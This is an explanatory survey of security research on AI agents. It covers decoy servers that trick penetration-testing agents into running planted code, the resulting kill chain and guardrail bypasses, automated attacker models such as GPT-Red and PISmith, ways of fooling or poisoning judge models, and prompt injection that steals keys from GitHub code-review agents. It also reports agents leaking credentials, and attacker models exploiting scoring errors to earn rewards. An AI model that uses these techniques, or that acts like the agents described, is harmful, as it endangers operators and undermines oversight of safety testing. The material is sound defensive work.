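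Those models are now old, and the team expected attackers to adapt by telling their agents to avoid known decoys or by filtering out known phrases. They argued that defenders would still benefit, because an attacker who must supervise each agent can't run as many. Mantis reacts to what an agent does and cannot identify who sent it, so a decoy that defeats a criminal's agent will also defeat a hired tester's agent running the same software.

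By August 2025, other researchers were relying less on injection. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) described 15 techniques for misleading, exposing or trapping hostile agents. Most of these techniques exploited other weaknesses, such as a model's biases and limited memory. They reported protecting 11 capture-the-flag machines with a 100 percent success rate. They also showed that a target could induce an agent to run untrusted code, which became the central step of the 2026 attack.

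### The attack on CAI

Also in August 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning published an attack on CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source security-agent framework with thousands of users. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, who works at Oracle, discovered and reported the vulnerability.

The attack needed only a web page. The agent first requested the server's headers and saw nothing unusual. It then fetched the page, which contained a fake note to the system. According to the note, the page had a vulnerability, and an agent ordered to exploit it should run an encoded command. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine, so the researchers intercepted it. The sequence took less than 20 seconds. In another variant, the agent sent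 its environment variables, including an access key, to the attacker's server.

CAI already wrapped server replies in a marker containing an instruction to treat them as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suggest that the model treated the marker as a sign of trustworthy content, though they report no test of this explanation. Later experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the style of a passage can affect a model more than the tags around it.

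The pair tried 14 variants, which differed mainly in how they disguised the command, and made ten attempts with each. Their reported success rate of 100 percent means that every variant worked at least once. Of the 140 attempts, 128 succeeded, or 91.4 percent. The rate ranged from 70 percent for instructions hidden in comments to 100 percent for undisguised ones.

They then added four layers of defence:

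- The agent can run its commands inside a container.
- CAI checks the replies to web requests for signs of injection and labels them as external data.
- CAI refuses to write scripts that would decode and run a hidden command.
- Pattern matching and a model check what goes into the agent and what comes out.

With these defences on, all 140 attempts failed. This is weak evidence that the defences would stop new attacks, because the pair tested them on the attacks they were designed to stop. One check looks for a phrase that appeared in some of those attacks. The pair call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to open ways around it.

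### The 2026 study and its kill chain

In June 2026 Pasquini, who had led the work on Mantis, and colleagues at the security company Cracken published a much broader study of 12 open-source tools, including CAI. In their threat model, the attacker controls only the target and doesn't know who is running the test, or with which tool or model. The attacker's main goal is to take over the computer on which the tester runs the agent.

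To favor the tools, Pasquini and colleagues turned on every optional sandbox and guardrail. They also assumed that operators had changed default passwords and wiped the worker after each test, even where the documentation didn't ask for it. No human approved the agents' commands.

They describe the attack as a kill chain, the security industry's term for the ordered stages of an intrusion:

1. The attacker gets the agent to run the attacker's code on the worker.
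2. The attacker moves from the worker to a more privileged part of the system, usually the orchestrator.
3. The attacker makes this access permanent, so that it survives when the operator wipes the worker.
4. The attacker breaks out of the sandbox.
5. The attacker controls the operator's machine and can continue from there as in any other intrusion.

Some tools let an attacker skip stages of the attack. Three of them had no sandbox, so any code the agent ran was running directly on the operator's machine. An attacker who reaches only the worker can still use it to attack other people or search it for keys and records.

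### Deception without an injected instruction

Mantis relied on planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues write that such attacks are now "mostly ineffective" because modern models recognise the injected text, but they give no failure rate. The claim probably holds best for fixed text like Mantis's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used an attacker that could revise its emails after each attempt, and it still steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost every scenario.

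The new method resembles phishing. The decoy server offers something an attacker would want, along with a program that appears necessary to get it. The surrounding files make this seem plausible, and the program does what its documentation describes. The server contains no instructions addressed to the agent, which infers on its own that it should download and run the program. The agent usually inspects the program first, but the researchers had hidden the harmful function well enough for the program to pass.

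A prompt injection filter looks for instructions to the model, and this server contains none. Everything on it looks like the careless mistakes that testers hope to find. A filter strict enough to remove such material would also remove the discoveries that clients pay for. Labelling the target's output as data doesn't help either, because the agent already treats it as data and draws a false conclusion from it. Malware that convincingly appears legitimate fools an analysis model in much the same way.

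To measure how often the deception works, the team rebuilt ten of the 12 tools in OpenCode, a general framework for agents, by copying their system prompts and main tool interfaces. They left out Artemis and nebula because they couldn't reproduce them faithfully. They ran each agent with three proprietary models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three open-weight ones (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested each pairing once on each of three decoy servers, for a total of 180 runs. The agent's task was a full penetration test of the server. A run ended when the planted code created a marker file on the worker, when the agent declared itself finished, or after 70 turns.

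The agents found, downloaded and ran the planted program in 176 of the 180 runs (97.8 percent), even though they had been told that they were in an untrusted environment. In the other four runs, three with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.5, the model refused to start the test. These refusals are little reassurance, because the models were declining to hack at all, and a professional tool has to overcome that reluctance to be useful.

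### How far the 97.8 percent carries

With one run per combination, the experiment can't show how consistently any single pairing of agent and model behaves. This hardly affects the average, since all 176 runs that got under way ended the same way. The small number of decoys is a bigger limitation. The researchers made all three themselves, using an approach they had chosen because it worked reliably, and designed each server around the trap. An agent would have much more to do on a real company's network. In the Mantis tests, agents that failed to exploit a decoy sometimes moved on to the real service and never received the injection. The 97.8 percent is therefore an estimate of how often an agent falls for a well-made trap once it encounters one, and such traps will be far less common in real tests.

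Because the team rebuilt the agents in a common framework, the ten results are also less independent than results from ten separate products would be. Changing the prompts and tool interfaces made almost no difference, but a feature of an original tool that the team didn't copy might have mattered. The team also checked the attack manually from end to end. Their findings about keys and containers don't depend on the rebuilt agents, because they came from the original tools' code, in versions that the paper identifies.

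Cracken sells an AI security platform, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper cites that platform among the industry's offensive tools, but the study covers only open-source ones. The team also released BlackSea, which uses the same manipulation techniques to defend machines against hostile agents. Cracken could benefit if readers concluded that free tools are unsafe and that deception works, but the paper describes the flaws in enough detail for the tools' developers to check them.

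### From the worker to the operator's machine

In 11 of the 12 tools, an attacker with code on the worker could steal secrets such as model keys or records of other tests. In ten, the attacker could gain lasting access by changing the tool's code or configuration. Ten tools allowed some form of escape to the host, and eight of those let the attacker run any code there. These totals include the three tools with no sandbox.

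Some of the weakness comes from the work itself. To identify a target's operating system, a scanner has to send specially constructed network packets, which containers don't normally permit. Developers therefore give the worker extra privileges, and each one makes escape easier. But the team found that many tools granted more privileges than the work required. In PentAGI's default setup, for example, the agent's container could control the software that manages all the containers on the machine, so code inside it could start a new container with access to the host's entire disk.

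In AIRecon, an attacker could combine small mistakes. The worker shared the host's network, and the orchestrator ran on the host and accepted chat messages without a password. Code on the worker could therefore pose as the user in a message to the orchestrator and ask the model to run a Python program, which the orchestrator would run on the host. Little distinguished this request from a real one, because it arrived through the user's own channel, which nobody had listed as hostile.

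RedAmon kept its worker and orchestrator in separate containers but gave both the same internal key. With that key, code on the worker could read the stored conversations of every user on the platform, including the names of their targets and any passwords they had typed in. One hostile target could therefore expose the weaknesses of other clients. CAI's first layer of defence in 2025 was its container, which Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warned was only as strong as the underlying container software. In 2026, an attacker didn't need a flaw in that software, because CAI launched its production container with full privileges, which gave code inside it several ways to take over the host.

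STRIX, the most popular of the 12 tools by GitHub rating, did much better. Its agent fell for the deception like the others, and an attacker could misuse its worker, but the team found no reliable way to steal secrets, stay in the system or reach the host. STRIX also had weaknesses in how it separated tool output from conversation. The comparison suggests that a tool's architecture affects the damage more than its model's judgment does. The architecture the team proposes treats the worker as hostile from the start.

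Penetration-testing agents are built to read replies from their targets. Yet most of these tools put keys, administrative rights or a route to the host within the worker's reach. The designers hadn't limited the worker's powers to suit hostile input, so this exposure was unintended.

### Guardrails that checked only proposals

Seven of the 12 tools had guardrails. Some kept lists of permitted or forbidden commands, and others checked whether an action was within the scope of the test. CAI also looked for prompt injection, and xalgorix decoded disguised commands before checking them. Pasquini and colleagues got past the guardrails in all seven.

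All of these guardrails ran in the orchestrator and examined the commands the model proposed. RedAmon, for example, checks the target against a list of about 150 protected domains, including government and bank websites, when the operator sets up a test. A judge model also reviews each tool call. Suppose the agent proposes to run a program it has downloaded. The command names no protected domain and looks like a normal part of the test, so the guardrail lets it through. The program then connects to the attacker, who sends commands directly to the worker.

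Those commands never pass through the orchestrator, so neither the list nor the judge applies to them. The attacker can scan a government website from the tester's address while the user interface shows a normal test. To notice, the operator would have to read the container's raw logs, which few people do routinely. A more accurate judge in the same position would also fail. To enforce the scope of a test, a control has to act on the worker's actual network traffic, from a place the worker can't alter.

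Checks on proposed commands are unreliable even before an attacker takes over the worker. The researchers point out that a guardrail may block a forbidden scan when the agent types it directly but allow it when the agent runs the same command from a script it has saved. An agent could do this by accident. They argue more generally that a hallucination or planning error can lead an agent to the same harmful action as a hostile target can, so containment protects against both.

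T Y and Nath offer a more general explanation in their September 2026 survey. They argue that developers designed today's guardrails for chatbots, on four assumptions that penetration-testing agents break:

| Assumption | What happens in a penetration test |
|---|---|
| A human supervises the model | The agent often works through a whole test without approval |
| Each exchange is a single turn | An attack can spread over many steps that look harmless one at a time |
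| Input comes through trusted channels | Much of the input comes from a target that an attacker may control |
| The output is only text | Software turns the output into commands and runs them |

The last assumption best explains the failure that Pasquini and colleagues found. A guardrail that screens a proposed command evaluates its text, but the harm comes from what happens after the command runs. T Y and Nath also describe "policy proximity", where an authorised command and an unauthorised one can be almost identical, so a filter that classifies commands by how dangerous they sound will often be wrong.

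The survey also rates 20 agent frameworks and gives 15 of them a "high" rating for exposure to attacks through what the agent reads while running. These ratings are based on published designs rather than attack tests, and they can go out of date when a tool changes. For instance, the survey gave PentestGPT only a moderate rating for attacks through its tools, partly because a human supervised its actions. The version in the June 2026 study had no human approval step, and code on its worker could take over its orchestrator.

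### Text that stops an agent

Planted text still works on 2026 models when the target's owner wants to halt the agent instead of steering it. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a defensive use of the trick tried in GuardBreaker against malware scanners. Tracebit, which sells decoys, built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. In some runs it added one decoy secret containing a short text on a subject that models refuse to discuss. Text about dangerous biology worked on Western models, and text about politically sensitive topics worked on Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers.

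The researchers scored 152 runs on five models, all instructed to act as a red team. The decoy reduced the share of runs in which agents gained full administrator access from 57 to 5 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 93 percent to zero. Kimi K2.6 was the most resistant, but the share of its runs that completed at least one attack route still fell from 80 to 22 percent. Finding text that worked took many attempts, because strings that caused a refusal on their own mostly failed once the agent had tens of thousands of tokens of other material in its context.

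These results qualify the statement that injections no longer work, but they don't contradict the June study. The text only has to set off a safety mechanism to cause a refusal, whereas a takeover requires the model to carry out the attacker's plan. The runs without the text had no decoy at all, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy, though an ordinary decoy secret would be unlikely to stop an agent so completely. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, notes that the method works only on agents with guardrails and expects more attackers to use local models that have none. Tracebit hadn't yet tested such models. A professional tester could also switch to a model without guardrails, but would then lose the model's refusal to begin, which was the only thing that stopped any run in the June study.

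In an authorised test, the harness should record that a halted run is unfinished and where it stopped, so that a human or another model can continue from there. Otherwise the client may take a short list of findings as proof that the system is secure.

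## Automated attack testing: the attacking model and the judge

People write attacks slowly, and a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may resist those but fail against new ones. Developers have therefore started using one model to write attacks on another, often with a third model to judge whether each attack worked. The developer's own test then contains hostile text, since the target reads the attacks and the judge reads replies that the attacks helped shape.

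### The loop

The harness gives the attacker model a goal, such as making the target upload a private file. The attacker writes text, the harness places it where the target will read it, and the target answers or acts. A judge then scores the result. It can be a language model or an ordinary program that checks whether the file left the machine.

In the simplest version, the attacker uses the score to revise its text, and nothing carries over to the next test. In the more powerful version, the score is a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacker's weights so that it writes more of whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes an early loop of this kind, in which a general model proposed goals and a separate attacker received rewards based on both moderation models and fixed rules.

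### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI announced a much larger version, GPT-Red, on July 15, 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. They trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They used self-play, training the attacker and a group of defender models at the same time so that each side's progress made the other's task harder.

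Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as searching the web, answering email or editing code. The harness picks a point where outside text would reach the defender and pauses the defender there. The attacker is given the user's latest message and the original text at that point, but it can change only a marked part, such as the body of one email, a single search result or a few unprivileged files. It can't change the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the defender. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The harness then discards the practice attempts, inserts the submitted text and resumes the defender.

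Without this confinement, the attacker could earn rewards by editing things no outsider could reach, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that never happen. Programs and language models check each submission against the rules, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The checking models are also hostile-input components, because they read text from an attacker that gains by getting past them. Wallace and colleagues call the checks highly effective but give no error rate.

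The attacking model still has more information than most real attackers would. After a practice attempt, it sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, and it often gets the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. The defender also lacks the protections that surround a model in a real product. Both conditions make attacks easier, which suits training but tends to overstate the risk from an outsider.

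The rewards depend on the type of attack. For text hidden in outside material, the attacker earns a reward if its submission obeys the rules and achieves the goal. The defender has to resist the attack and finish the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. When the attack is a user message that conflicts with higher-priority instructions, a program can often determine the result, for example by checking whether a secret number appears in the answer. For attempts to obtain forbidden content, the harness uses a rubric that measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The harness rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation or similar change.

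In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training it against many defenders pushed it to look for each defender's weaknesses.

### What GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI recreated the scenarios of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and human attackers in 13 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Some of that advantage came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

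GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent its attack to the live agent with fake metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real system, so the result is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do if it had to practise on the live agent.

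During training, GPT-Red discovered the forged-reasoning attack that Ye and colleagues found independently. Attacks of this type succeeded about 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9 percent of them.

Other figures for GPT-5.6 vary widely because they come from different sets of attacks. OpenAI reports that the model failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are placed in a user's message. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that fewer than 23 percent of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90 percent on an older GPT-5. OpenAI had kept the stronger half of one collection of attacks out of training to use as a test. GPT-Red was trained against models up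 to GPT-5.5, so none of these figures measures how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker trained specifically on it.

### PISmith: a small attacker with public code

GPT-Red required the resources of a leading laboratory, but a useful attacker can be far smaller. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with four billion parameters on just 100 examples. The attacker could send text to the target and read the reply, but not see any probabilities. Its reward was 1 if the reply carried out the injected task and 0 if it didn't. GPT-4o-mini judged whether attacks had succeeded.

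A strong defence makes this kind of training difficult, because almost every attempt earns 0. The standard method they started from generates a group of attempts and compares each with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for one attempt, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes similar text more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. If all the attempts fail, every A is zero and the attacker learns nothing. If one in ten succeeds, the success gets an A of about 3 and each failure about −0.33. The nine failures together have as much weight in the update as the one success, although they contain little information about what would work. The attacker also tends to copy its few successes so closely that it stops trying anything else.

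Yin and colleagues added a bonus for variety that switches on when the attacker's output becomes too uniform, and they multiplied the advantage, A, of rare successes by up to five in their example. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, a single attack succeeded 87 percent of the time on average across 13 benchmarks. That rate was 57 percent without the multiplier, 9 percent without the variety bonus and 5 percent without either.

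Against agents on InjecAgent, which tests a single decision, single attacks succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. AgentDojo was harder because the agent works through a whole task and the benchmark checks whether it actually sent the money or the email. Single attacks on GPT-5-nano succeeded 24 percent of the time on AgentDojo, and 52 percent with more varied training data. The commercial models in these tests were all small, so the results don't show how well PISmith would work against a leading one.

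Yin and colleagues published the code for PISmith so that others could test defences. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, will keep GPT-Red internal so that its attack skills don't reach the public. That secrecy is less valuable now that anyone can use PISmith to train a modest attacking model, though not one with GPT-Red's range.

### A threat model for the test harness

An automated test has its own assets, including the attacker model, its collection of working attacks, and the scores developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. An outsider might want to steal the attacks, but the attacker model can also damage the test on its own because training rewards it for high scores. The table separates what researchers have documented from what is only inferred from the design.

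| What can go wrong | Basis |
|---|---|
| The target's reply leads the judge to a wrong score | Documented in experiments |
| The attacker learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring | Documented, including in OpenAI's attacker training |
| Someone alters the judge's instructions or training data | Documented in experiments |
| Someone steals the attacker model or its attacks | Reasoning; OpenAI's secrecy is a precaution against it |
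| The target's reply steers the attacker model, which may have a command line | Reasoning |
| Attack text in the logs steers a model that summarises them | Reasoning, based on how injected text spreads between agents |
| Attack text from the logs ends up in another model's training data by accident | Reasoning |

A thief could use the attacker model's saved attacks without stealing the model itself. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against GPT models that were not involved in that training, and the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Not every attack transfers between models, but a stolen collection would be most useful against products whose owners are slow to update. The attacks reserved for testing must also be kept out of training, because if a developer accidentally trains on them, later scores will partly measure what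 the model has memorised.

### Attack text in the logs

The log of a successful attack contains text known to work, followed by a record of a model obeying it. A developer with thousands of such logs will naturally ask another model to summarise them. The judge was built to read this material, but the summariser may be an ordinary office assistant that can send messages or edit the bug list. It would then be exposed to hostile input it was not meant to receive.

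Wallace and colleagues report no such accident, but the step itself is plausible, because the *Kill-Chain Canaries* experiments tracked injected text as it passed from agent to agent. Publishing an attack can spread its text further. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red includes an example attack that worked on GPT-5.1, so any browsing agent that opens the page will read it. GPT-5.6 ignored the same attack, and there is no evidence that the page has misled an agent.

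Training on attack logs carries a different risk. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and rewarded it for resisting them. If the same logs were accidentally included in a general training corpus, a model would learn to predict them without that reward, including the replies in which a target obeyed the attack. Nobody has shown how much this would matter with a realistic amount of logs in the corpus.

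A summariser seldom needs the exact words of an attack, so the harness can replace them with an identifier and keep the original in a separate store with restricted access. It should do the same with the target's reply, because a target often repeats the text that misled it. If a model must read the full log, it should have no tools, and nothing should act automatically on its output.

### How judges go wrong

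A judge can mistakenly count a failed attack as a success, which rewards the attacker, or miss a successful one, which rewards the defender. Reinforcement learning can encourage either mistake even when nobody intends it.

GPT-Red's developers saw an attacker exploit a scoring program's error. The target had instructions to avoid Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this one. Where the rewards are symmetrical, the same error also penalises the target for answering a reasonable request, and could train it to refuse such requests.

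Language model judges can be even easier to satisfy. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works on judges and reviewed 45. One of these found that judges often accepted an answer consisting only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, with error rates of 80 to 90 percent in some cases. A model in training learned the trick by itself and began producing almost nothing but such openings.

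An attacker can also influence the judge through the target's reply. In another study, the attacker told the target to put emojis inside the words of its harmful reply. The emojis changed how the judge's software split the words into tokens, which made the words harder for the judge to recognise. Across ten judges, detection of unsafe content fell by 12 percent on average, but for one judge it fell from 71.9 to 3.5 percent.

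Attacks on the judge's training data or written criteria are harder to notice. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoning 1 percent of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. In another, the researchers made small edits to the judge's written criteria. The judge still did well on its usual benchmark, but its accuracy on harmlessness questions outside that benchmark fell by up to 27.9 percent. When the researchers used the judge's verdicts to train another model, that model acquired the same bias. The criteria therefore need the same protection as the harness's code.

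### How often deliberate attacks on judges succeed

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested four types of attack on five judges. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The most effective type, which used a genetic algorithm to revise its text repeatedly, succeeded 73.8 percent of the time against Gemma-3-4B, 72.3 percent against the larger Gemma-3-27B, 45.7 percent against GPT-4 and 42.9 percent against Claude 3 Opus.

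Maloyan and Namiot conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. The smallest judge, Llama-3.2-3B, had a rate of 58.2 percent, well below both Gemma models. When they counted only changed verdicts, the larger Gemma was more vulnerable than the smaller one, at 53.7 percent compared with 35.6 percent. Training and model family probably matter at least as much as size.

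Attacks developed on one open judge model also worked on another in 50.5 to 62.6 percent of cases, but on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus in only 22.4 to 35.2 percent. A developer who uses a well-known open model as a judge should therefore assume that attackers can develop attacks on their own copy.

Both commercial models in that study are now old. A later version of *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included GPT-5, and attacks against it succeeded 82.8 percent of the time on average. That rate overstates the harm, because any rise in the score that better content couldn't explain counted as a success, and GPT-5's scores usually moved only slightly. A small shift on a ten-point scale does little harm unless the harness turns the score into a pass or fail and the reply is close to the threshold.

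The wording of the judge's instructions greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. One attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5 percent of the time with one standard set of instructions and 96.25 percent with another. An improved set lowered the rate to 14.17 percent.

### Defences for judges

Li and colleagues also compared eight defences, using judges that scored translations. Without a defence, about 60 percent of attacks succeeded. The table shows five of the eight defences. For filters and detectors, "normal use preserved" is the share of honest inputs they let through. For the other defences, it measures how well the defence preserved the judge's scores on honest inputs.

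| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal use preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Filtering out passages with statistically unusual wording | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Asking another model to detect attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Marking where the reply begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the judge's instructions after the reply | 63.8% | 92.2% |

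Defences that only rearrange the prompt had almost no effect on attacks. The strongest defence made the judge nearly useless for honest replies. A detector was the best compromise, but it blocked a third of honest inputs. The harness in an attack test can't just discard blocked replies, because they may include the most successful attacks. Li and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew which defence they faced, but an attacker model that trains against the same harness for weeks could learn its defences from the scores.

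Maloyan and Namiot got better results by having several judges vote. Attacks succeeded 10.2 to 19.3 percent of the time against a panel of seven models of different types. A panel that size requires seven times as many judgments as a single judge, and voting helps less if the models share a weakness. *ATTCK-R* (2026) warns that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with a similar structure, so its errors don't average out over a large test.

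The best protection is to check the outcome of an attack directly, without relying on a judge's opinion. If the attacker's goal was a bank transfer, the harness can check the account, as AgentDojo does, and nothing the target writes will change the balance. The check still needs careful design, as the Chinese reply showed. Many goals can't be checked this way, though, and a harness that tests for harmful advice has to judge the advice itself.

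### What judge errors do to the result

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model with 1,000 attacks each. In reality, 400 attacks succeed against the old model and 20 against the new one, a twentyfold improvement. The table shows what the developer would report with two faulty judges.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 400 | 20 |
| Reported if the judge counts 10% of failures as successes | 460 | 118 |
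| Reported if the judge misses half of the successes | 200 | 10 |

With the first judge, the improvement looks less than fourfold, and most of the new model's reported failures never happened. With the second, the improvement still looks twentyfold, but both models appear to fail half as often as they do, and nothing in the results would make the developer suspicious.

In general, let θ be the real success rate, f the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and m the share of successes that it misses. The reported rate p is then, on average:

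p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent formula and reverse it to recover the real rate:

θ = (p − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the new model and the first judge, this gives (0.118 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 2 percent, which is correct. But the developer has to estimate f and m from a sample labeled by people, and small errors matter when real successes are rare. If the developer puts f at 8 percent instead of 10, the corrected rate is 4.1 percent, about double the true rate. At 12 percent, it is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that weak judges also bring the denominator close to zero. If f and m are both 45 percent, an error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

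The formula also helps interpret GPT-5.6's failure rate of 0.05 percent on direct injections. The scoring can't have counted many failed attacks as successes, or the rate would be higher. It could still have missed real successes, and the low rate doesn't show whether it did.

Repeated attempts make false successes far more common. Some tests try thousands of variations of an attack and count the set as a success if the judge accepts one. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, 1,000 failures have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice by comparing four judges' verdicts with human labels for more than 6,000 replies to attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and many attacks owed part of their reported success to the judges' mistakes. The sample included only replies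 that another automated judge had marked as harmful, so it left out the easy refusals that judges usually get right.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64 and 36 percent, which made Haiku look more vulnerable than Sonnet.

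This arithmetic assumes that f and m stay fixed, but they may change in a training loop. Each time the judge wrongly accepts an attack, the attacker learns to write similar ones, so f can rise during training. *ATTCK-R* adds that a judge's mistakes during a conversation change what the attacker tries next, and correcting the final score can't undo that. Error rates measured before training may therefore be badly out of date by the end.

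Developers need new human labels from the latest round, collected separately for each model they compare. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported rate by the share of the judge's successes that people confirm. In the example with the first judge, people would confirm 87 percent of the reported successes against the old model but only 17 percent of those against the new one, so applying the same correction to both would be badly wrong. The labellers should also check some attacks that the judge marked as failures, because any successes it missed will be among them.

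## Code reviewers in build pipelines that outsiders can write to

A code reviewer receives hostile input without seeking it out, unlike a penetration-testing agent, which has to go to its target. Projects on the hosting service GitHub let strangers copy their code, edit the copy and propose merging the edits, which is called a pull request. Many projects now have a language model review pull requests automatically. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 30,300 automation files on GitHub referred to Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for such work. The count doesn't show how many of those projects let strangers trigger the agent.

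### How a review job runs

Microsoft (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which has five steps:

1. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, adds a workflow file to the repository (the project's store of code). The file names an event, such as a new pull request, and the steps to take when it happens.
2. A stranger edits a fork, their own copy of the repository, and opens a pull request.
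3. GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, and gives it the credentials that the workflow calls for.
4. The runner fetches the proposed code. The harness puts the title, description, comments and changed lines into the model's prompt, and the model can often open other files.
5. The harness posts the model's findings on the pull request. Some agents can also edit files and commit changes.

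The stranger writes most of what the model reads in step 4, including text that people don't see. For example, GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays a description, but the model may receive the raw text.

In the sample workflow for Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, the job has a key for paid access to Claude and a GitHub token that can read the code and comment on pull requests. Other jobs have cloud credentials or package-publishing tokens. Models tend to protect well-known kinds of keys but may not recognise others. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes a workflow that logged in to Google Cloud and left a credentials file on the runner. When Wiz's researchers filed a public issue on the project asking for an inventory of changes, Gemini printed the file's contents in the workflow log.

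### Why reviewers need the riskier trigger

GitHub's ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, protects projects against hostile forks. According to GitHub's documentation, a run triggered from a fork gets a read-only token and no other secrets, and may have to wait for approval. The alternative, `pull_request_target`, gives the run a writable token and all the repository's secrets, even when the change comes from a fork. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) advises using this trigger only when necessary.

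A model-driven reviewer often needs one of the withheld secrets, the key for calling the model. A project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' code therefore has a strong reason to switch triggers. Isbarov and colleagues switched triggers to test Google's reviewer, and Google documents this option with a security warning.

Switching to `pull_request_target` also removes the approval step. According to a comparison by RunsOn, a company that supplies runners, GitHub by default waits for approval before running `pull_request` workflows on a first-time contributor's change, but it always runs `pull_request_target` workflows immediately.

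### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) introduced the security reviewer on August 6 to analyse every new pull request (PR) automatically. The announcement didn't mention any restriction to trusted authors. The tool's README, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, now warns that it is not hardened against prompt injection and "should only be used to review trusted PRs". Anthropic added the warning after a researcher stole the tool's keys through the title of a PR. Under the warning, text from strangers counts as unintended exposure for this component, even though its job is to read suspicious code.

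The README also recommends a GitHub setting that holds every outside contributor's change for approval. The setting is stricter than GitHub's default, so a maintainer has to turn it on. If RunsOn's comparison is right, the setting has no effect under `pull_request_target`, the configuration that gives the reviewer its key when a stranger submits a change. Approval also requires a maintainer to spot an attack before the security tool has looked at the code. Isbarov and colleagues add that approval controls whether the agent starts but doesn't constrain it afterwards.

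### Attacks that reached keys

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) described workflows that pasted public text into a prompt and gave the model both tools and keys. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells a scanner for such flaws. The affected products were Google's Gemini CLI, Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex action and GitHub's AI Inference, and at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable workflows. The main demonstration used a private copy of a Google repository in which Gemini sorted incoming issues. Extra instructions in a fake bug report led the agent to copy its test keys into the text of the issue. On a public project, anyone could have read them.

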